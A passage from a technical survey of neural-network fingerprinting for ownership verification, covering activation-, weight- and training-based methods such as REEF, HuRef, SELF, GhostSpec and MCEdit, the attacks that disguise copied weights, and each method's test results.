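where $z$ describes a variation of the input and the weights $w_i^f$ show how much each part of it matters. Jia and colleagues join the weights from all the reference inputs into one long vector, $W_f = (w_1^f, \dots, w_n^f)$, and measure

$$D(f, g) = 1 - \frac{W_f \cdot W_g}{\|W_f\|\,\|W_g\|}.$$

The networks' own weights cannot be compared this way if their architectures differ, as *A Zest of LIME* points out, but the linear approximations can, because they always have the same form. ZEST also needs only black-box access. It relies on a copy still responding to the same parts of each input.

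Jia and colleagues divide the distance between two models by the average distance over reference pairs, and call the models related if the result is below 1. This rule seems lenient. If the reference pairs are unrelated models, it would call some of them related, because some distances must fall below the average unless all are equal. Yao and colleagues later applied their removal attack to older methods of this kind.

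### Looking for traces of the training data

Pooled membership inference looks for a pattern that the training data leaves behind. Membership inference normally tests whether a model was trained on a particular example, which is difficult when the model generalises well. *Robust and Lossless Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks via Pooled Membership Inference* (Wu, 2022) makes the task easier by pooling hundreds of examples.

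The owner prepares $m$ small sets of pictures, all of the same class and each containing $n$ pictures. One set comes from the protected model's training data and the others do not. The verifier runs them all through the suspect model, collects the logits, and rescales them so that each logit has the same average and spread across the sets. The distance between two sets with logit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is estimated by

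$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(u_i \cdot u_j + v_i \cdot v_j - u_i \cdot v_j - u_j \cdot v_i\big).$$

With this formula, the comparison estimates how far apart the average logits of the two sets are. A clustering procedure repeatedly merges the closest groups until two remain, and the guess for the training set comes from the smaller one. The owner repeats this 100 times with different pictures. Random guessing would be right $1/m$ of the time, so a much higher success rate is evidence that the suspect model was trained on that data.

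With five sets of 300 pictures, the test identified the right set 99.9 per cent of the time for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten classes. Chance would give 20 per cent. The rate was only 31 per cent for LeNet-5, a small network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

Wu then fine-tuned the models on other pictures from the same dataset. The ResNet-34 rate stayed at 99.9 per cent and the LeNet-5 rate rose to 37 per cent. Wu explains that data from the same source helps the model fit its original training pictures, which preserves or widens the difference between pictures it has seen and those it has not. Pruning has no such effect and deletes some of the weights that produce the difference. The rate fell in most tests as Wu pruned more weights, though it usually remained well above chance. Wu did not test long training on unrelated data, which does not train the model to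 keep fitting the old pictures.

The method works across architectures and needs only the suspect model's logits. Its main weakness is that it detects use of the training data, and an independent model may have used the same data. The test would probably flag a network trained from scratch on the same CIFAR-10 pictures as a copy. Wu compared the results with random guessing and did not test independent models, so the evidence supports the method only for owners whose training data is private.

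### The geometry of a language model's activity

Most of the language-model successors examine internal activity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If a model processes $n$ prompts, the hidden states of their last tokens at one layer form a table $X$ with $n$ rows. A second model gives a table $Y$, which may have a different number of columns, and these columns don't naturally correspond to those of $X$.

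REEF, a method from 2025, avoids matching the columns by comparing relations among prompts. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the verifier runs 200 prompts through both models and calculates $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each entry of $K$ shows how similarly the first model represents two of the prompts. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well the two patterns agree:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\,\text{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

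Here $H$ subtracts averages and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Shuffling the units multiplies $X$ by a permutation matrix $P$. Since $PP^\top$ is the identity, $(XP)(XP)^\top = XX^\top$, so the shuffle makes no difference. Rotating the hidden states or multiplying them all by a constant makes no difference either. Both $K$ and $L$ are $n$ by $n$, so the architectures can differ, but the verifier needs white-box access.

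REEF's scores stay above 0.99 even after training on 700 billion further tokens, but a high score is weak evidence that one model was derived from another. Tang and colleagues calculated CKA for two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, and got 0.976. Random vectors with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the matrices $K$ and $L$ look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

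The correction didn't solve the problem for real models. Seven unrelated language models still had an average similarity of 0.69, and every pair scored above 0.6. The average was 0.46 when random weights replaced the trained ones, so training seems to make the models more alike. Qwen3-1.7B Base was more similar to Qwen2.5-7B Base (0.685) than to its own instruction-following version (0.674).

Another weakness of CKA is that its value can sometimes be changed greatly without much change in what a network does, as Davari and colleagues (2022) demonstrate in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*.

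### How attention changes with one word

AttnDiff looks at how a model's attention shifts when the meaning of a sentence reverses. In each layer of a typical language model, several attention heads calculate how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, write pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" intersect and another that they "always" do. If $A$ is a head's table of attention weights for the first prompt and $\tilde A$ its table for the second, the method keeps the three largest singular values of

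$$\Delta A = \tilde A - A.$$

Singular values measure the strength of the main patterns in a table. The verifier joins these values across all heads and layers, repeats the process for 60 prompt pairs, and compares the two models with CKA. The method needs white-box access to attention weights, but the models can have different numbers of layers and heads.

Taking the difference greatly affects the measured similarity. CodeLlama and Llemma are versions of Llama 2 trained further on about 500 and 700 billion tokens, respectively. When Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary attention tables, the two models' similarity to Llama 2 was 0.51 and 0.29, but when they used differences, both scored about 0.99. Further training had apparently changed where the models' attention goes much more than how it responds to a contradiction.

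AttnDiff is less convincing on unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues report scores below 0.22 for unrelated architectures in one set of tests. In their larger evaluation of 36 derived and 33 unrelated models, however, a threshold of 0.25 caught every derived model but also flagged eight unrelated ones, giving a precision of 0.818. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed these false positives, but the test then missed eight derived models.

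When Tang and colleagues ran AttnDiff on their own collection, unrelated models scored 0.751 on average, and only 28.6 per cent of unrelated pairs scored below 0.5. They used different models and wrote their own prompt pairs, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

### The path through the layers

Two models may reach similar hidden states by different routes. TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, therefore measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the last token's hidden state after $l$ layers, and let $d^{(l)} = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}$ be the change made by the next layer. For each prompt and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

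$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|d^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}, \qquad \delta^{(l)} = \rho^{(l)} - \rho^{(l-1)}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(0)}\|$$

If the hidden state has length 10 and the layer changes it by a vector of length 3, then $\rho$ is 0.3. If the following layer has a $\rho$ of 0.5, its $\delta$ is 0.2. The third number, $e$, is the distance from the starting point. This distance stays small if successive layers undo one another's changes.

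All models might make a large change in their last layers, so sharing that pattern would be weak evidence of descent. TrFP therefore subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer and divides by the overall spread, leaving only the differences between prompts. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' three numbers for each prompt and layer, and averages the results. If one model is deeper, it matches layers by relative depth. Shuffling the units doesn't change the lengths, so the fingerprint also stays the same, apart from rounding. The verifier again needs white-box access.

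The scores for copies of Llama-2-7B show how well both recent methods tolerate further training:

| Copy of Llama-2-7B | AttnDiff (Zhang and colleagues) | AttnDiff (Tang and colleagues) | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance model, 5 million further tokens | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama, 500 billion | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Llemma, 700 billion | 0.986 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.884 |

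The rehearsed prompts of *SRAF* succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time on CodeLlama and Llemma. Comparing them with internal patterns is not quite fair, since the prompts needed only black-box access, but it shows how much of a model's internal pattern can remain after its answers to particular queries have changed.

TrFP's similarity was lower after other changes, averaging 0.88 for quantised models and 0.81 for merged ones. A version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 2.7 billion weights and then trained further scored 0.910, but its score rose to 0.9996 after fine-tuning on conversations. Fine-tuning does not restore deleted components, so this may be an error.

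In the main test, Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with a pool of 56 models from seven families. At a similarity threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. The average similarity was 0.887 for related pairs and 0.248 for unrelated ones. TrFP separated the two groups much more clearly than REEF or AttnDiff did on the same models. But the 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, too few to show that false accusations would be rare.

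## Using properties of the weights that alterations leave intact

A verifier who can inspect a language model's internal activity can usually read its weights too, and comparing weights avoids having to choose prompts. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, sets the values of billions of weights that start out random. Later training usually changes these values only slightly, whereas models trained separately have very different weights.

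*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares two models by joining all of each model's weights into one long vector and calculating the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Ten models derived from LLaMA-7B all scored at least 0.995 against it, including two trained further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. Four independent models of the same size and design scored at most 0.015. The vector's direction also changes less as pretraining goes on. In a model with 350 million weights, the cosine between versions saved 50,000 steps apart rose from 0.56 early in training to 0.94 near the end.

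Zeng and colleagues then tried to change a copy's direction by penalising similarity to the original direction during fine-tuning. By the time the cosine had fallen to 0.97, the copy's average score on eight benchmarks had dropped from 62.5 to 40.3, and at 0.87 it was close to chance. They conclude that a copy can hardly change direction without losing its abilities. That is true of this kind of training, but an attacker has a much easier way to change the direction.

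### Rearranging weights without changing the model

Let $Q$ and $K$ be the matrices of query and key weights in one attention head, and let each row of $H$ be the hidden state of one token. The head bases its attention on the scores

$$(HQ)(HK)^\top = H\,QK^\top H^\top,$$

so only the product $QK^\top$ matters. An attacker can pick any invertible matrix $R$, replace $Q$ with $QR$ and replace $K$ with $KR^{-\top}$, the original $K$ multiplied by the transposed inverse of $R$. The product stays the same:

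$$(QR)(KR^{-\top})^\top = QRR^{-1}K^\top = QK^\top.$$

For a small example, take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad R^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The disguised matrices are

$$QR = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad KR^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

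and multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = QK^\top.$$

The cosine between the old and new weights is 0.88. If the top-right entry of $R$ were 10 instead of 1, the cosine would be 0.18, and the head would still compute exactly the same scores.

An attacker can alter the matrices that produce a head's output in the same way, because only their product affects the result. An attacker can also permute the coordinates of the hidden state, as long as every layer uses the same new order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six such changes, including rotations of the hidden state, and warns that there may be more.

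The way a model encodes word order can restrict these changes. Llama and many other models use rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of numbers in each query and key through angles that depend on the token's position. If $\Theta$ is the combined turn for two tokens, their score depends on $Q\Theta K^\top$. After the attacker's change this becomes $QR\Theta R^{-1}K^\top$, which in general equals the original only if $R\Theta = \Theta R$. For a single pair of numbers, $R$ must then have the form

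$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. The $R$ in the example does not have this form, so it would change the behaviour of a rotary model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, therefore build their disguises for such models from small separate blocks.

This restriction does little to protect a direct comparison of weights, because an attacker can still turn every pair by 90 degrees, which makes the new $Q$ exactly perpendicular to the old one.

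### Products that cancel the disguise

HuRef responds by comparing combinations of weights in which the attacker's matrices cancel out. Let $V$ and $O$ be the value and output matrices of the attention layer, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the two matrices of the feed-forward part that follows it, and let each row of $X$ be the model's embedding of one token, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. The three invariant terms are

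$$M_a = XQK^\top X^\top, \qquad M_b = XVOX^\top, \qquad M_f = XW_1W_2X^\top.$$

The products inside HuRef's terms cancel any change that replaces $Q$ with $QR$ and $K$ with $KR^{-\top}$. Multiplying by the embeddings $X$ on both sides cancels a permutation of the hidden state, because the attacker has to permute the embeddings in the same way. HuRef uses the embeddings of 4,096 tokens that are rare in ordinary text, since fine-tuning probably changes those least. It calculates the terms for the last two layers and compares them by cosine similarity.

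For thirteen models derived from LLaMA-7B, the similarity to the original was between 0.83 and 1.00. When Zeng and colleagues trained four small models on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, the similarity between them was about 0.02. Most pairs among 24 independent public models also scored close to zero, but two OPT models of different sizes reached 0.46.

That exception matters because further training lowers the score of genuine copies. CodeLlama scores only 0.255 against Llama-2-7B, so any threshold low enough to classify it as a copy would also misclassify the pair of OPT models as copies.

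Zeng and colleagues state that their analysis covers every disguise that preserves both the design and the output of the model, but their equations leave out normalisation. Most language models rescale the hidden state before each layer and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. An attacker can divide one gain by three and multiply the matching rows of $Q$, $K$ and the layer's other input matrices by three. This leaves the output unchanged, but in the small example it changes the diagonal of $QK^\top$ from 2 and 1 to 2 and 9. A verifier can undo the change by multiplying the gains into the weights before comparing them. Any method that relies on $QK^\top$ and skips this step is vulnerable to the attack.

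### Singular values and eigenvalues

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, dispense with the embeddings and so with the choice of tokens. They use two products of the attention weights:

$$S = QK^\top, \qquad E = Q^\top K.$$

If an attacker permutes the hidden state with a matrix $P$ and also applies $R$, the products become

$$S' = PSP^\top, \qquad E' = R^\top E R^{-\top}.$$

A permutation never changes a matrix's singular values, so those of $S$ survive. The change to $E$ preserves its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves alone. In the small example, $E$ starts as a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the disguise turns it into

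$$E' = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are still 2 and 1.

SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers. It scales each list to unit length and adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists. A total below 24 counts as evidence of copying.

There is a mathematical reason to expect singular values to survive modest fine-tuning. If training adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $S$, then no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta$:

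$$|\sigma_i(S+\Delta) - \sigma_i(S)| \le \|\Delta\|_2.$$

Eigenvalues have a weaker guarantee. For small changes to the weights, the corresponding limit on how far they can move is multiplied by a sensitivity factor, which averaged between 21 and 35 in each of the first eight layers of Llama-2-7B and reached 931 for one eigenvalue. In practice the eigenvalues moved much less than this limit allows, and they separated related from unrelated models better than the singular values did.

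The choice of layers makes a large difference. With the first eight layers, every unrelated pair was at least 11 units further apart than the most distant related pair. With the last eight, related and unrelated pairs overlapped. Zhang and colleagues compared these settings on the same models they use to demonstrate the method, and chose the threshold that was most accurate on the LeaFBench benchmark, so pairs of new models will probably separate a little less cleanly.

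### Matching the layers of models with different depths

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, uses the singular values of $QK^\top$ and of the value–output product $VO$ in every layer. Earlier work found that fine-tuning mainly affects the directions with small singular values, so Wang and colleagues keep only the largest singular values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the mean squared difference between each layer of one model and each layer of the other.

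The models may have different numbers of layers, because someone has removed some or inserted new ones. GhostSpec looks for the cheapest way to match the layers in order, with a penalty for each one it skips. If the average difference along the best match is $d$, the similarity score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-\tau)}},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply the score falls and $\tau$ is the difference at which it equals 0.5. An exact copy with disguised weights scores 0.976, the top of the scale in practice. A quicker version compares only how the average singular value rises and falls from layer to layer.

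The following table compares the three methods on copies of Llama-2-7B and on independent models. Zhang and colleagues report the HuRef scores for the copies alongside their own. For SELF, a lower number means a closer match.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | HuRef similarity | SELF distance | GhostSpec similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned for conversation | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.976 |
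| Chinese-language model, 13 billion further tokens | 0.500 | 1.2 | – |
| CodeLlama, 500 billion | 0.255 | 12.7 | – |
| Llemma, 700 billion | 0.226 | 12.7 | 0.953 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion weights | 0.493 | 23.3 | – |
| The same, then trained further | 0.351 | 16.8 | 0.889 |
| Pruned to 2.7 billion weights, then trained further | 0.458 | 9.8 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (independent) | – | 57.4 | 0.000 |
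| OPT-6.7B (independent) | 0.000 | 108.4 | 0.503 |

HuRef's scores support the warning by Tang and colleagues about long further training and structured pruning, but SELF and GhostSpec still recognised every copy in the table. The margins can be small. The copy pruned to 1.3 billion weights was less than one unit below SELF's threshold, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model derived from Qwen2.5-7B, was at a distance of 21.0 from it. The closest independent model to Llama-2-7B in SELF's tests was Mistral-7B, at 34.5.

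GhostSpec has a different weakness. OPT-6.7B's score of 0.503 means that its average difference from Llama-2-7B was almost exactly $\tau$, although the two are unrelated. GhostSpec had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed copies and false alarms, of 0.987 on its 55 test pairs, but Wang and colleagues chose the best threshold for those pairs knowing which were related. A verifier would not know this about an unfamiliar suspect.

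Milder pruning and quantisation hardly affect SELF or GhostSpec. SELF gave distances of about 3 for three copies with individual weights removed, and 0.02 for a four-bit copy. GhostSpec scored 0.965 on a copy that had 70 per cent of its weights removed and then underwent some retraining.

Merged models are also easy to recognise when each parent has a substantial share. EvoLLM-jp-7B was about 2 units from each of its three parents, and GhostSpec gave a score of 0.976 to a merge that included Llama-2-7B. But the parents of a merged model usually share an ancestor, so close matches to all of them may reveal only that ancestor. SELF missed one merged model, dot-v2.7, in which TinyLlama had a very small share.

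### Recovering the transformation itself

A verifier can also try to work out how the attacker rearranged the weights. Tang and colleagues describe AWM, which aligns the coordinates of two models before measuring their similarity. MDIR, from *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025), aims to reconstruct the relation between two sets of weights and attach a p-value to it.

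When the relation is a rotation, linear algebra offers a standard way to find it. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are matching tables of weights, such as the embeddings of tokens that both models share. The verifier looks for the orthogonal matrix $U$, one that preserves lengths and angles, which brings $AU$ as close as possible to $B$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of $A^\top B$:

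$$A^\top B = L\Sigma N^\top \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = LN^\top.$$

An attacker who rotates the hidden state has to use the same rotation throughout the network, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received. The verifier can therefore estimate the rotation $U$ from one set of weights, undo it, and check whether other weights then match between the two models. Two unrelated models will also have a best-fitting $U$, but undoing it should not make the rest of their weights match.

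MDIR calculates its p-value by comparing the trace of $U$, the sum of its diagonal entries, with the trace of an orthogonal matrix drawn at random, with every rotation equally likely. The trace of a random orthogonal matrix is typically within 2 or 3 of zero, however large the matrix is. If two sets of weights already line up, $U$ is close to the identity matrix, whose trace is 4,096 for a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. The bell curve is unreliable so far from the average, so MDIR uses large deviation theory, which estimates the probability of extreme results.

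A p-value of this kind removes the need to set a threshold from a handful of independent models, which is an advantage over SELF and GhostSpec. But it measures only how unlikely the match would be if the two models' coordinates were related at random. Models that share a random starting point or some components could violate that assumption even if neither is a copy of the other. A tiny p-value would establish that the weights are related, but the owner would still have to show how they came to be related.

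### The spread of attention weights by layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, propose a much simpler test. They calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in each attention matrix, layer by layer. For the query matrices $Q_1, \dots, Q_L$ of a model with $L$ layers, this gives

$$s_l = \text{std}(Q_l), \qquad \hat s_l = \frac{s_l - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

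They do the same for the key, value and output matrices and measure the correlation between two models' curves. If one model has more layers, they stretch the shorter curve by interpolation.

The curves stayed almost the same when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, and in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for reasoning. They remained similar when Qwen's developers turned a 1.8-billion-weight model into a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the alternative feed-forward parts. Yoon and colleagues do not guarantee the method for models with fewer than one billion weights.

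Their evidence on long further training is weaker. It rests on Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, which they say descends from Qwen2.5-14B, but this is disputed, so using it as evidence assumes what they set out to prove. Most pairs of models in their comparison also had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, which leaves much less room to set a threshold than similarities near zero would.

Yoon and colleagues state that the method tolerates permutations and linear changes to the weights. Permutations are harmless because reordering a matrix's entries doesn't change their standard deviation. But an attacker can multiply $Q$ by 3 and $K$ by one third in a single layer. This triples the query curve at that layer but leaves $QK^\top$ unchanged, even with rotary position encoding. With a different factor for each layer, the attacker could completely change the query and key curves. The test is therefore useful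 for spotting undisguised copies, but it doesn't defend against a careful attacker.

### Low-frequency patterns in image classifiers

The weights of image classifiers have another property that can be compared. These classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, each a grid of weights. *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats these grids like small pictures and splits them into smooth and finely varying patterns.

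The tool is the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. For a row of $N$ weights $f_0, \dots, f_{N-1}$, the strength of the pattern with frequency $u$ is, up to a constant,

$$F_u = \sum_{x=0}^{N-1} f_x \cos\left(\frac{\pi u(2x+1)}{2N}\right).$$

A row of three equal weights has only the lowest frequency, while the row 1, −2, 1 has only the highest. The method applies the three-dimensional version to each filter, across its height, width and input channels.

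The designers tested the idea on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 88.33 per cent accuracy. Setting the lowest third of the frequencies to zero cut the accuracy to 19.31 per cent, but setting the highest third to 1 left it at 87.61. The second change still shifted the decision boundary and changed every weight in the filters. *IPGuard*'s matching rate fell from 100 to 39 per cent, and the similarity score of an older fingerprint based on first-layer weights fell from 100 to 47. A rate of 39 per cent would still exceed the 25 per cent threshold that Yao and colleagues found for *IPGuard* on CIFAR-10, although they used a different network.

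The defence uses only the frequencies that this attack leaves unchanged. It takes the lower two thirds of the frequencies from an early layer, usually the first, joins them into one vector, and multiplies that vector by a random matrix generated from the owner's identity. The owner registers the resulting fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date and later compares the fingerprint with the suspect model's by cosine similarity.

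| Alteration of the CIFAR-10 AlexNet | Accuracy | Frequency fingerprint | Older weight fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of weights pruned | 88.35% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Two sixteenths of filters pruned | 85.60% | 97.84% | 97.84% |
| Fine-tuned on the same data | 89.34% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Highest third of frequencies set to 1 | 87.61% | 100.00% | 46.87% |

The fingerprint takes 0.04 seconds to make, compared with nearly five minutes for *IPGuard*, and two independently trained networks scored only 6 and 3 per cent. For ordinary alterations, however, the new fingerprint is no better than the older one. The new fingerprint scores perfectly against the frequency attack because the attack changes only the frequencies that the fingerprint ignores. When the fingerprint was extended to the lowest four fifths of the frequencies, the same attack cut the score to 56.50 per cent.

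They also simulated an attacker who knows the method and sets randomly chosen coefficients to random values. To push the similarity below 50 per cent, this attacker had to change 40 per cent of the coefficients, which reduced the accuracy to 31.69 per cent. A less crude attacker could shuffle the first layer's filters without losing any accuracy, and the comparison would probably fail unless the verifier matched up the filters first.

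The method also needs neighbouring weights to be spatially or sequentially related, as they are in a filter. The order of the coordinates in a language model's hidden state has no spatial or sequential meaning. The designers leave models with less structured weights to future work.

### Copies that these methods cannot reach

All of these methods need access to the model's weights, which an ordinary online interface doesn't provide. If a host runs a stolen model behind an API, someone must first persuade or compel the host to disclose the weights. SELF assumes that a trusted verifier gets temporary access to both models during an investigation.

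HuRef is designed to reduce how much the parties have to reveal. Each company calculates the invariant terms itself, and a neural network turns them into a picture of a dog. Models with the same ancestor should produce similar pictures. A dishonest company could publish a picture made from another model, so in a later version Zeng and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done honestly without disclosing its inputs, though the host of the suspect model still has to take part.

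Fingerprints based on weights cannot detect distillation into fresh weights, even with full access to the suspect model. Zhang and colleagues ran SELF on FuseLLM-7B, which started from the weights of Llama-2-7B and also learned from the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its distance to Llama-2-7B was 0.4, but its distances to the other two were 56.5 and 44.6, well above the threshold of 24. They also tested three models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Each was within 5 units of the Qwen or Llama model whose weights it had started from, so SELF identified the source of the weights, which was not the teacher, R1.

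## Training identifying behaviour into the model

A student model distilled from another model learns only from that model's answers, so the original model's owner needs a mark in those answers to recognise the copy. The owner can add this mark before releasing the model.

Embedding also lets the owner design a durable fingerprint instead of searching for one. The owner can pick a reply that unrelated models hardly ever give, train the model until it gives that reply reliably, and make the fingerprint more resistant to a particular alteration, as MergePrint does for merging.

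### Secret questions with fixed replies

Instructional Fingerprinting (IF in the merging tests above) is a simple version of this idea. It uses eight secret queries, each a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and Cyrillic characters with a hint that this is a fingerprint message. The owner fine-tunes the model to answer all eight with the same sentence, which ends in the Japanese word for hedgehog. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method using 128 training examples: the eight secret pairs, eight similar-looking queries with ordinary replies, and 112 ordinary instructions. A verifier needs only one exact match out of eight, because an unrelated model has practically no chance of producing that sentence.

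The reply's improbability also makes it hard to teach. Suppose training must raise the probability of one word to 95 per cent, which is 2.9 in log-odds. A word that starts at 2 per cent has log-odds of −3.9, so training must raise them by 6.8. A word that starts at one in a billion has log-odds of −20.7, so training must raise them by 23.7, and must do this for every such word in the reply. Larger increases generally require larger changes to the weights, which the model also uses to answer ordinary questions.

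Perinucleus fingerprints, which Nasery and colleagues introduced in 2025, use replies that are unlikely but plausible. The nucleus is the smallest set of likely next words whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 80 per cent. The owner asks the unmarked model an ordinary question and picks a word from just outside this set. Asked for the official language of Germany, the marked model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German". In longer replies, the model's own most likely words follow the chosen word, so only one word needs much training.

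Tests of Instructional Fingerprinting support this reasoning. *CTCC* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method noticeably lowered the performance of two Llama models across 19 benchmark tasks, and attributes this mostly to rare characters and replies unrelated to the query. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 Perinucleus pairs to Llama-3.1-8B without making it less useful.

Having many pairs also allows a threshold that doesn't depend on a sample of innocent models. If the owner draws the unlikely word at random from three candidates, a model with no connection to that draw matches it at most one time in three. With 1,024 pairs and a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the number of matches $m$ must satisfy

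$$m \ge \frac{1024}{3} + \sqrt{\frac{1024}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 400.8,$$

so the verifier needs 401 matches, or 39 per cent.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* by altering three fingerprinted language models. Pruning half the weights removed both fingerprints from all three. After 18 ordinary fine-tuning runs, the verifier could reliably detect each fingerprint in only one of the resulting models.

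The Perinucleus results partly reflect strict test rules. Replies could run to several sentences, and a single changed word counted as a miss. The 39 per cent threshold is also far above what unmarked models score. When Sun and colleagues added various system prompts to a marked Qwen2.5-7B, it matched 5 to 21 per cent of the queries, which was below the threshold, although the unmarked model had matched none. However, after each of four fine-tuning runs on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, none of the 1,024 replies remained.

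### Editing a reply into the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network to teach a handful of replies. Knowledge editing, a technique for correcting single facts in a language model, changes only a few layers. It treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that stores values under keys. The key $k$ is the pattern of activity that a query produces, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $Wk$ that influences the answer. To add a fingerprint, the owner finds a value $v_1$ that produces the secret reply and changes $W$ so that it turns the query's key $k_1$ into $v_1$.

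Many edited fingerprints build on AlphaEdit, a method that also protects existing knowledge. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys from ordinary text, and let $P$ be a matrix that keeps only directions which those keys hardly use, so that $PK_0 \approx 0$. The owner looks for a change $\Delta$ with

$$(W + \Delta P)k_1 \approx v_1, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0.$$

Suppose all ordinary keys point along $(1, 0)$ and the fingerprint's key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An edit that responds only to the second coordinate changes the output for the fingerprint query and leaves the ordinary outputs unchanged.

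FPEdit, from 2025, uses short capitalised phrases such as "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER" as queries. It raises the probability of the secret reply and lowers that of every other word in the vocabulary. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, argue that this wastes effort on words that were never likely to appear. Their method, MCEdit, looks only at the strongest rival. It penalises an edit unless the right word $y$ satisfies

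$$\log p(y) - \max_{y' \neq y} \log p(y') \ge \tau.$$

The left side equals the logit margin, so this is the same kind of safety margin that protects a query near an image classifier's decision boundary. With $\tau = 1$, the right word must be at least 2.7 times as likely as any other.

MCEdit also trains the model on five acceptable replies to each query instead of one, so the fingerprint can survive an alteration that suppresses some of them. For one query, the fourth reply accounted for nearly 40 per cent of successes before four-bit quantisation and none afterwards, while the second rose to over 40 per cent. Having several replies helped more than the margin did. When Li and colleagues pruned 40 per cent of a Llama model's weights, the success rate was 90 per cent with the full method, 89 per cent without the margin and 81 per cent with only one reply per query.

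They built two versions, one that calculates the edit directly and another that trains a second network to produce it. These are the success rates for Qwen3-8B with ten queries:

| Alteration | FPEdit | MCEdit, calculated | MCEdit, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 66% | 80% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 73% | 90% | 77% |
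| Eight-bit quantisation | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Four-bit quantisation | 15% | 59% | 92% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 49% | 80% | 100% |
| 40% of weights pruned | 8% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between MCEdit and FPEdit was similarly wide after merging. Li and colleagues merged the marked model with Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety model given a relative weight of 0.2 or 0.4. FPEdit's success rate fell to 64 per cent at 0.2 and 4 per cent at 0.4, while the calculated version of MCEdit averaged 95 per cent. Adding ten pairs to Qwen3-8B by editing took under four minutes, and the calculated version left average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks almost unchanged.

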